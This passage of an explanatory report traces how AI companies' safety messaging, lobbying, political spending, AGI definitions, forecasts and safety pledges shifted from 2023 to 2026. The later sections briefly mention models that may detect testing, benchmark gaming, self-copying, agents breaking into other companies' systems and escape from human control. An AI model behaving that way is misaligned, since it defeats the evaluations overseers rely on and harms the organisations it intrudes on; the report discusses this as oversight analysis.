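| OpenAI | Opposed it and asked for federal rules | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead; spoke well of the law after the signing |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step after the signing |
| Google | Expressed concerns | Said little in public, while industry groups lobbied against it |

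The companies' warmer response reflected the bill's modest demands more than a change in their views. The bill required developers to publish a plan and be honest about it, which was roughly what Anthropic had proposed in July 2024, and most leading developers had already promised to publish such plans. Anthropic endorsed the bill even though it lacked the liability rule that the company had called the core of its own proposal.

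### Paris and Washington, 2025

Governments focused on safety at their first international AI summit, in Britain in November 2023. By the time they met in Paris in February 2025, Donald Trump had returned to the presidency and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model that came close to the best American ones and seemed to cost much less.

In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said. He also advised governments to be suspicious when a large established company asks for safety regulation, because the rules might serve the company more than the public. Andreessen and Ng had made the same accusation in 2023. Now that the US administration was making it too, a developer that asked for licensing could no longer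 expect much goodwill from the White House.

The Future of Life Institute quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out. Amodei, by contrast, called the summit a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency.

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. It wanted a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government, and relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. It also wanted the legal right to train models on copyrighted material, which would save it a great deal of money, and warned that without this right the race with China would effectively be over. Kwon had mentioned China in a few lines of his 2024 letter, but OpenAI now cited competition with China as a reason for nearly everything it requested.

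Altman testified on May 8, 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing about winning the AI race. He accepted the idea of a light federal framework but had changed his mind about government approval.

| Subject | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | May 16, Senate: "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" | May 8, Senate: requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" |
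| How bad it could get | January, interview: "lights out for all of us" | June 10, essay: "impressive but manageable" |

Altman's two statements to the Senate partly conflict. In 2023 he wanted licenses only for the most capable models, while a general approval requirement could cover much weaker ones. But a license is a form of government approval, and in 2025 he did not ask for an exception that would keep licensing for the most capable models.

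### The promise of abundance

The essay in the table's last row is Altman's "The Gentle Singularity". *Singularity* is an old term for the point at which machines improve so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Altman wrote that this takeoff had already begun and would feel gentle because people quickly get used to marvels. He expected intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, with intelligence eventually almost too cheap to meter. He acknowledged that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but wrote that society would be rich enough to consider policies that were unthinkable before.

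Altman still acknowledged the danger. In the essay, he called for solving the *alignment problem*, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. In 2015 he had argued that a machine indifferent to people could wipe them out. Ten years later he presented solving that problem as a step toward shared prosperity. He wrote more about the speed of progress than about evidence that researchers were close to solving it.

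Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a short letter called "Personal Superintelligence" on July 30, 2025. He wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta would give everyone their own, to help them create things, be better friends and pursue their goals. He contrasted this with the plans of unnamed others who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave people living on handouts. He suggested that the most useful devices would be glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. Meta sells such glasses. He also mentioned new safety concerns and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, a noticeable retreat for a company that had opposed SB 1047 partly to protect open releases.

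### The political funds

In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of *super PACs*. These are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network had $100 million to support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those who would hold the industry back. Its main donors were Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network wanted light national rules that would override state laws, an effect lawyers call *pre-emption*.

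A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to support stricter rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to its affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, in two payments in February and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) specified that the group could not use the money to influence any candidate's election. The donation can still help campaigns indirectly, because a group that receives money for public education can spend more of its other donations on them. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Anthropic's first payment made up only a quarter of what the nonprofit had raised by the end of June. Critics cited in Citation Needed's *Public First* suspect that the policies the group promotes would benefit Anthropic.

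Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The donation figures come from Reuters and from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Large known donations | $50 million from Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm; $25 million from the Brockmans | $40 million from Anthropic to the nonprofit; $1 million from Amodei personally |
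| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites another count, from the tracker Tech Influence Watch, which puts all AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. This figure is probably lower because it excludes other races, such as the Florida governor's race, and costs that the groups include in their own totals.

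The 41 wins by candidates Leading the Future supported are weak evidence of its influence, because it gave mostly to candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. They had spent far more on a single Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent over $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

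The victory may have done the industry more harm than good. OpenAI employees had already objected to Brockman's role, and at a tense meeting in May they pressed the company's head of global affairs to explain its links with the fund, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1, OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to any super PAC and that the Brockmans had donated personally. Some employees gave money to the other side. Inc. (2026) reported that people who listed OpenAI as their employer had donated about $220,000 directly to Bores, Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the author of Colorado's AI law. In September, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to donate more because the fund had become "so much of a distraction for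 people here".

By November, candidates could use the industry's support for their opponents against them. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's Republican arm and a related super PAC spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Democrats did very well in general that night, so the AI money may not have decided the race.

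Wiener and Rutinel both won seats in Congress with help from Public First. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertising for Florida's new governor, Byron Donalds, who then came out in favor of state AI laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The money could still help block bills, since blocking a bill in the Senate takes far fewer votes than passing one.

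### Why the message changed

By 2025 hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT without a catastrophe. This may have persuaded company leaders that AI was less dangerous than they had feared, and it counts somewhat in favor of Altman's policy of gradual release. But Altman had proposed licensing because of more powerful models still to come, and the lack of a catastrophe with weaker ones reveals little about their risks. OpenAI still described the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" in November 2025, in a post quoted by the Future of Life Institute, and Google DeepMind widened its safety framework that year to cover rogue AI. DeepSeek's breakthrough made any delay that bound only American companies look like a greater disadvantage, but Kwon had used the argument about China five months before it.

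The change of government explains more. In August 2024, Kwon praised President Biden's executive order and the new federal AI Safety Institute. Seven months later, OpenAI asked the Trump administration for a voluntary partnership. OpenAI preferred federal to state rules under both presidents, but it asked for lighter federal rules under Trump, who wanted fewer. AI executives also paid for good relations with the new government. Common Dreams cites a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen of more than $220 million in donations to Trump's super PAC and other projects associated with him. But Trump was still president in October 2026, when Reuters reported that OpenAI's executives were stepping up their calls for federal safety rules. By then AI agents had broken into other companies' systems and voters had turned against the industry, so the companies had to consider more than the president's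 preferences.

Investment in AI companies grew sharply in the same period, which may have made reassurance more tempting. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $300 billion the following March, and investors who pay such prices expect fast growth. Andreessen Horowitz owned a stake in OpenAI and also financed Leading the Future. But large investors evidently do not require reassurance, since Anthropic continued to warn about catastrophe and supported SB 53 while raising billions, at a valuation of $183 billion by September 2025.

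A company might also talk less about extreme risks as it grows because it has more to lose. In a discussion on the newsletter Obsolete, one contributor suggested that talk of extinction helps a small company attract talent and attention, but that ordinary corporate pressures take over once it is big. Google fits this explanation well. The leaders of its research laboratory, DeepMind, regularly discuss extreme risks, while the leaders of the parent company, which has a huge advertising business, do not. Anthropic is a counterexample, because in July 2026, when it was far larger than in 2024, it called for governments to be able to block dangerous models. Its business may have given it different incentives, since a reputation for caution helps to sell AI to corporate customers.

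OpenAI's lobbying changed less than Altman's speeches did, since the company had already resisted strict duties in Brussels in 2022. By 2025 legislators were writing AI bills and the White House distrusted companies that asked for regulation, so repeating the 2023 request for licenses would have had more drawbacks and fewer benefits for OpenAI.

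## 2018 to 2026: How the promise of AGI was made, redefined and played down

The licenses Altman requested in 2023 and the abundance he promised in 2025 both depended on machines that nobody had built yet. OpenAI had made building them its mission in its Charter of April 2018, a short statement of principles that defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A year later, in *The OpenAI Mission*, co-founders Brockman and Sutskever gave nearly the same definition and announced a new legal structure, which they wanted mainly to raise more capital.

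### What would count as AGI

OpenAI's definition is hard to apply. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks which people a system has to outperform, whether anyone could measure this before employers had put the system to work, and how to put a value on many jobs. OpenAI's later web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor work.

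Google DeepMind's leaders define AGI by mental abilities instead. In January 2026 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that a system must have every cognitive capability people have, "and I mean all" (transcribed in Marcus, 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). He said it would need to be capable of inventing a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, and would also need physical skill. He did not consider it enough to solve open problems in mathematics, which AI systems were already doing.

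Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, sets a lower bar for *minimal AGI*, which can do the mental tasks most people typically do, than for *full AGI*, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he would test a system on a broad set of ordinary human tasks. If it passed them all, teams with full access to its workings would spend months searching for a weak point. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg told Patel that no set of tests could cover everything people do, so a serious search that finds nothing has to be enough.

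Anthropic's Amodei mostly avoids the term AGI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It has no body, but can work alone through a computer for days or weeks. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has dismissed AGI milestones as benchmark hacking. According to Reuters, he would instead look for 10% growth in the world economy.

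The four systems below are imaginary, and the verdicts follow from the wording of each definition.

| System | OpenAI, 2018 | Legg's minimal AGI | Hassabis | Amodei's powerful AI | Nadella's growth test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does most paid work better than people, but has no original scientific ideas | Pass | Probably | Fail | Fail | Only if growth follows |
| Outdoes Nobel winners at a computer, but cannot control a body | Depends on how much valuable work is manual | Pass, if it also handles everyday mental tasks | Fail | Pass | Only if growth follows |
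| Has every human ability, but never leaves the laboratory | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Raises growth to 10%, but needs constant supervision | Fail | Probably not | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Executives can therefore agree about what a system does but disagree about whether it is AGI. In late 2025 Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that it had not changed the world much. Under Nadella's test, a system that had changed the world so little would not count as AGI. In September 2026 Legg called it premature to declare that AGI had arrived, despite recent claims by executives at Nvidia and OpenAI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

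### The clause in the Microsoft contract

For almost seven years, the definition of AGI also affected who owned OpenAI's technology. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Fortune (2024) quotes company wording that OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licenses would not cover AGI. Heise's *General artificial intelligence* reports that the clause was meant to prevent Microsoft from misusing AGI. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to build AGI by itself, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains.

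This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. Microsoft, which eventually invested about $13 billion, apparently obtained some protection in an undisclosed 2023 agreement, which The Information reported on in December 2024. According to the passage quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

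Summaries of that report differ on whether the profit is enough by itself. Heise treats it as sufficient. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* treats it as an extra condition, so the system would also have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work. The words "only when" fit The Decoder's version better.

A profit target makes sense in a contract, even though it is a poor measure of intelligence. OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn, and under this condition Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI could pay those investors in full. That was a long way off, since OpenAI was heading for a loss of about $5 billion in 2024 and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

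In October 2025 the two companies took the decision out of the board's hands. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, though the announcement included no definition for the panel to apply. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. But three things still depended on the panel or the declaration:

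- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Reuters put the share at about 20%.
- Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would lose its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers.

On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced another amendment, under which its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder also reported its removal. Reuters had compared the clause with early catastrophe bonds. Such bonds pay out after disasters, and the early ones led to lawsuits until issuers adopted measurable triggers such as wind speed.

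OpenAI's funding may still depend partly on AGI. Reuters cites a report that a large contribution from Amazon to OpenAI's $110 billion fundraising in early 2026 could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI.

### From 12 mentions to two

Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, an updated account of what guides OpenAI, one day before the company announced the new contract. The term AGI appears 12 times in the 2018 Charter and twice in the longer 2026 principles. *AI's big messaging pivot*, published in the newsletter Noahpinion, cited this count as a sign that OpenAI was talking about AGI less and less.

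The count exaggerates the retreat, because Altman also wrote about "superintelligence" and "truly general AI". A bigger change is that OpenAI no longer presents AGI as an endpoint. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In 2026 Altman wrote instead about society adapting to each new level of capability. He expected only that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further.

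Noahpinion connects the change to the industry's growing unpopularity and to a new message about jobs. As early as 2024, Fortune had suggested that OpenAI might be avoiding the term "AGI" because it frightened people. The promise of AGI may also have lost its appeal once Altman believed OpenAI had kept it. In January 2026, an interviewer told Hassabis that Altman wished everyone could agree that AI had "whooshed by" AGI and move on to superintelligence. Hassabis answered that he did not think AGI should become a marketing term.

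### AGI as "deep hype"

*Hype* means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and attract money or attention. It usually fades when the technology disappoints. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) calls the promise of AGI "deep hype" and argues that it lasts longer because it is about transforming civilization and has no fixed date.

On this account, vagueness helps to raise money. If nobody has settled what "general" means, a drug researcher and an army planner can both imagine the machine they need, and promoters can revise the promise after a setback. Because the date is also uncertain, investors feel they must act now in case AGI is near, but cannot complain that it is late. Venture capital funds are used to such bets, since one huge success can pay for many failures. Belsunces Gonçalves points to the $40 billion that OpenAI raised in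 2025, then the largest private funding round for a technology start-up, although researchers did not agree on what AGI was or whether it was feasible.

Promising AGI also gives people authority. Those who say they may cause either abundance or extinction seem to belong in any discussion of the future, while biased algorithms and energy use seem minor by comparison. Belsunces Gonçalves gives the example of Worldcoin, another Altman venture, which offers an identity and financial system for a world changed by AI. Altman could profit both from AI and from a proposed remedy for the problems it causes.

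OpenAI's history fits part of this. The company raised billions of dollars while its public definition of AGI was vague and its contractual one was secret, and Altman then moved on to superintelligence, which is no easier to define. But the vagueness also caused friction between OpenAI and Microsoft, and both eventually preferred fixed terms.

The claim that AGI promises are nearly impossible to verify is weaker. Belsunces Gonçalves lists several with dates, including Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance by 2028. He also treats AGI as technically infeasible, which is the point in dispute. He counts hopes, fears, calls for regulation and attacks on regulation as parts of the same dynamic, so it is hard to think of anything an AI executive could say that would count against his theory.

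Belsunces Gonçalves relies mainly on quotations, which cannot show whether investors were paying for AGI or for ChatGPT's growing sales. Microsoft, at least, bargained hard over current products and a share of revenue. He also dates the open letter calling for a pause in AI development to six days after Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, but it came out in March.

### Checking the forecasts

In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months (between June and September 2025), and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. He added that programmers would still have to decide what the software should do and how to design it.

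When the deadline passed, no public count showed that AI was writing 90% of code across the software industry. Amodei would have been wrong only about timing if AI reached 90% everywhere a year late, but wrong about scope if it reached 90% on time only at leading AI companies, because he spoke about code in general.

An AI company builds the model, employs experts in using it and has strong reasons to use it heavily, so a high share of AI-written code there would not show that AI writes 90% of the code at banks, hospitals or car manufacturers.

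AI can write 90% of the code without doing 90% of a programmer's job, because it can add code without replacing any that people used to write. If an engineer still writes as much code by hand as before, but AI brings the total to ten times the old amount, AI's share is 90%.

Elon Musk's forecast has failed more clearly. In March 2025 StartupCafe's *Director general Google DeepMind* reported his prediction that AGI would be available in 2026. With less than four weeks of the year left, no system meets Hassabis's definition, and Legg still expects even minimal AGI in the future. Musk's forecast could be correct only under a looser definition, such as whatever Altman meant when he said "we built AGI". Amodei was more cautious in 2024, when he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

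Hassabis appears to have been too cautious. Until January 2026 he kept to his estimate that AGI was five to ten years away, and then he shortened it repeatedly.

| Date of forecast | Time until AGI | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

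The first row comes from StartupCafe, the next two from Marcus and the last from Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), which notes that news outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures. So far, the only evidence against Hassabis's older estimate is that he changed his mind. If AGI has not arrived by 2031, the older estimate will have been the better one. Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as an ever-receding horizon, but Hassabis's dates have moved closer.

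It is too early to judge another cautious forecast. In March 2024 Legg said that AGI might be achieved soon but that practical deployment was "decades away", because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature, according to AI Business' *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024).

### The forecasts of late 2026

Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal's magazine in October 2026 that AGI was coming soon and that he was "updating nearer and nearer". He has proposed a demanding test for it, in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he acknowledged using urgent language partly to get governments, economists and the public to take the technology more seriously. But in April he called AI "a bit overhyped" for the coming year, though underappreciated over ten,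 according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.

Legg had kept to his 50% estimate for about 15 years, and in September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, as CNA reported. Hassabis expects AGI at about the same time, in 2028 or 2029, but his definition resembles what Legg calls full AGI. In the interview reported by The Decoder, Legg expected full AGI later, three to six years after minimal AGI, or roughly between 2031 and 2034.

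Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's forecasts, wrote in 2026 that AGI is not even close and will not arrive this decade. He sided with Hassabis's January estimate of five to ten years.

The research organization METR measures something narrower than AGI. Its *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) that the best models' horizon on its mostly software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The leading model at the time had a horizon of about an hour. It almost always completed tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours.

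Models have advanced a great deal since then. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw in OpenBSD that had escaped notice for 27 years, and results like that make it hard to dismiss the industry's promises about technical work as hype. But the evidence did not support Altman's "we built AGI", and a few months later he himself called AGI a "near-term thing" in an interview that Reuters cites. Longer time horizons would not show that AGI had been built, because a model still fails half of the tasks at the limit of its horizon. METR's figures also cover work whose results someone can check, so they provide little evidence about whether a system could come up with general relativity.

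## 2023 to 2026: Safety documents and pledges as public messages

A company decides whether to keep its pledges about testing and releasing models, whereas a forecast about AGI can fail for reasons that no company controls. Since 2023 the leading developers have made such pledges mainly in *safety frameworks*, which set out how a company will test its models and what it will do when one reaches a danger threshold. They publish the test results in *system cards*, which accompany new models.

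Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first such framework, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Under the policy, Anthropic tests new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons or copying themselves onto other computers. The results determine a model's AI Safety Level (ASL), and higher levels require stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised to hold back any model that was too risky until it had those safeguards.

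A framework can reassure even people who believe the companies' risk warnings. In it, a company concedes that a future model may be dangerous but promises to respond if it is, so readers only have to believe that the company will detect the danger and act on it. System cards then provide evidence that someone checked. In answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that government institutes and independent laboratories tested its models, and that it reported their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI therefore decides which findings are relevant. Good results can also mislead, since developers admit that a model may detect that it is being tested.

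Anthropic combined a warning with a reassurance when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company's modeling suggested someone might be able to synthesize a virus like COVID with the model's help. Anthropic released the model the same day with ASL-3 safeguards, which it called "precautionary and provisional" because it could not rule out the danger.

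In early 2025, US developers could publish safety documents late or not at all. Google DeepMind released its flagship model that spring weeks before publishing any safety report on it, and the first version of the report had few details. California's SB 53 has since made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers, but each developer still writes its own.

### Who is responsible and who is accountable

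De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety, and presented their paper, *What is Safety?*, at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They chose the three companies because their chatbots are widely used, and searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability". They had collected 75 documents from the top results by July 2025: 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces and nine help or research pages.

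They used *critical discourse analysis*, a method for studying how wording gives some people authority and draws attention away from others. They labeled passages by topic and then by rhetorical strategy, such as a metaphor or a claim to expertise, and compared the patterns across companies.

De and colleagues distinguish responsibility, a duty to prevent future harm, from accountability, an obligation to explain and justify past harm. The companies accepted some responsibility themselves and assigned some to governments, civil society and users. Google, for example, expects users to follow its list of prohibited uses and not to trust a system more than is justified.

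The companies were much vaguer about accountability. OpenAI wrote that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, a duty that no particular person could easily enforce. Google advised governments to be cautious about new liability rules because the wrong ones might "place unfair blame". Anthropic compared its evaluations with radiation monitoring at nuclear plants and test flights for new aircraft, but in those industries government inspectors can shut down a plant or ground an aircraft.

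The companies also presented safety as work that never ends. OpenAI justified releasing models gradually and learning from what happened by writing that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". De and colleagues argue that such language lets a company treat each failure as another lesson.

The study is an interpretive reading, and De and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might read the texts differently and that their findings do not generalize. They regard many of the companies' invitations to collaborate as symbolic, but the wording of an invitation cannot show this. It would help to know what happened to the people who accepted. The study did not examine the companies' internal practices or test how readers react.

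It also lacks a comparison with other industries. Drug and car manufacturers rarely explain on their websites who will pay after an accident either, because courts and contracts settle that. The vagueness may therefore be typical of corporate writing. There are also exceptions to it, such as the liability rule Anthropic proposed in its first letter on SB 1047.

### Anthropic's missing definition

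The 2023 policy defined ASL-2, for Anthropic's models at the time, and ASL-3, for the next level of risk. Anthropic also promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it could recognize the next danger before getting close to it. When Claude Opus 4 came out under ASL-3 protections, Obsolete pointed out that the policy, updated earlier that month, did not define ASL-4.

Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". A revision in October 2024 had redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of safeguards and dropped the requirement to define future levels in advance. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that Anthropic had originally also promised "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was approaching a threshold, and that these were still missing.

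The charge of backpedalling is fair, since Anthropic replaced a specific promise with a looser one seven months before the original was due. The claim that it did so "quietly" is only half right. The main list of changes did not mention the dropped promise, but a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the same page, did. Anthropic also disputed that it could change the policy at any time, because the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. That requirement is a real constraint, but it gives the public, to whom the promise was made, no say in the changes.

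The change made one of Anthropic's reassurances harder to check. The company announced that it had "ruled out" that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-4 protection, but outsiders could judge this only against a general threshold, with no agreed tests. Still, Anthropic kept the more demanding part of its pledge by applying ASL-3 safeguards before it was sure that the model needed them.

Anthropic made a larger revision in February 2026. In 2023 it had committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. The new version promised a delay only if Anthropic was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry. Kaplan told TIME that stopping alone while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. Anthropic now promised regular risk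 reports. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the first report on automated research and expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterward.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated the dangers of each model from low to critical and could release to the public only models rated "medium" or below after safeguards. In April 2025 it published a new version, which said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

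A company can reasonably defend such a clause. If a dangerous system is already on the market, a careful company may add little safety by holding back a similar one. Admitting this in advance is also more honest than making a strict promise and breaking it under pressure. Anthropic's October 2024 revision contained a similar clause.

The least careful developer could then lower everyone's standards, because each company that relaxes its safeguards gives the next one a reason to do the same. Altman's 2015 case for founding OpenAI had a similar weakness. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether a rival's system was high-risk and whether the rival's safeguards were comparable. The promise to announce any change is the most useful part for outsiders, who would at least know when to object.

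### How to tell whether a pledge is checkable

To be checkable, a pledge needs a named threshold, a named action, a date and someone outside the company who can report a breach. An event can replace the date, and unconditional pledges need no threshold.

| Pledge | Threshold | Action | Date | Who outside could report a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: define ASL-4 by the time it reaches ASL-3 | A model at ASL-3 | Publish the definition | When the first ASL-3 model arrives | Anyone who reads the policy |
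| Anthropic's trust, as reported in 2024: appoint three of five directors | None needed | Appoint them | November 2024 | Anyone who can find out who appointed the directors |
| OpenAI, 2025: announce any loosening prompted by a rival | A rival's high-risk system, as OpenAI judges it | Acknowledge the change | None | Only someone who can see an unannounced change |
| Altman, September 2026: give evaluators employee-like access | None needed | Give the access | None | The evaluators, if their contracts allow it |
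| Anthropic, by mid-2025: "committed to evolving our approach" | None | None | None | Nobody |

The first two pledges were the easiest to check, and Obsolete reported that Anthropic had apparently missed both. In May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors. The last pledge in the table is too vague to hold Anthropic to, because any change would fulfill it. Counting only broken promises is therefore unfair to companies that make specific ones.

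Some thresholds are specific, but the public cannot check whether they have been crossed. One of Anthropic's concerns how much AI speeds up the company's own research, and without outside review the public would have only Anthropic's account of this. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed.

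Cotra (2026) had argued a few weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that access does not solve everything. Companies do not usually make structured, standardized safety claims that anyone could verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on a safety benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company ran every test it had promised and still not know whether the model was safe.

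### METR's access at Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies then sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

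Under terms Anthropic announced on October 15, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic") adds that the company encourages staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague.

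METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's work on chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

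Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety. It compared the company's arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, and conceded that the parallel was imperfect. One important difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away. Amodei has called for laws that would require outside testing, but for now METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

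Redactions can remove much of the evidence readers need to check an evaluator's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from an earlier project, separate from the new arrangement. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence was missing.

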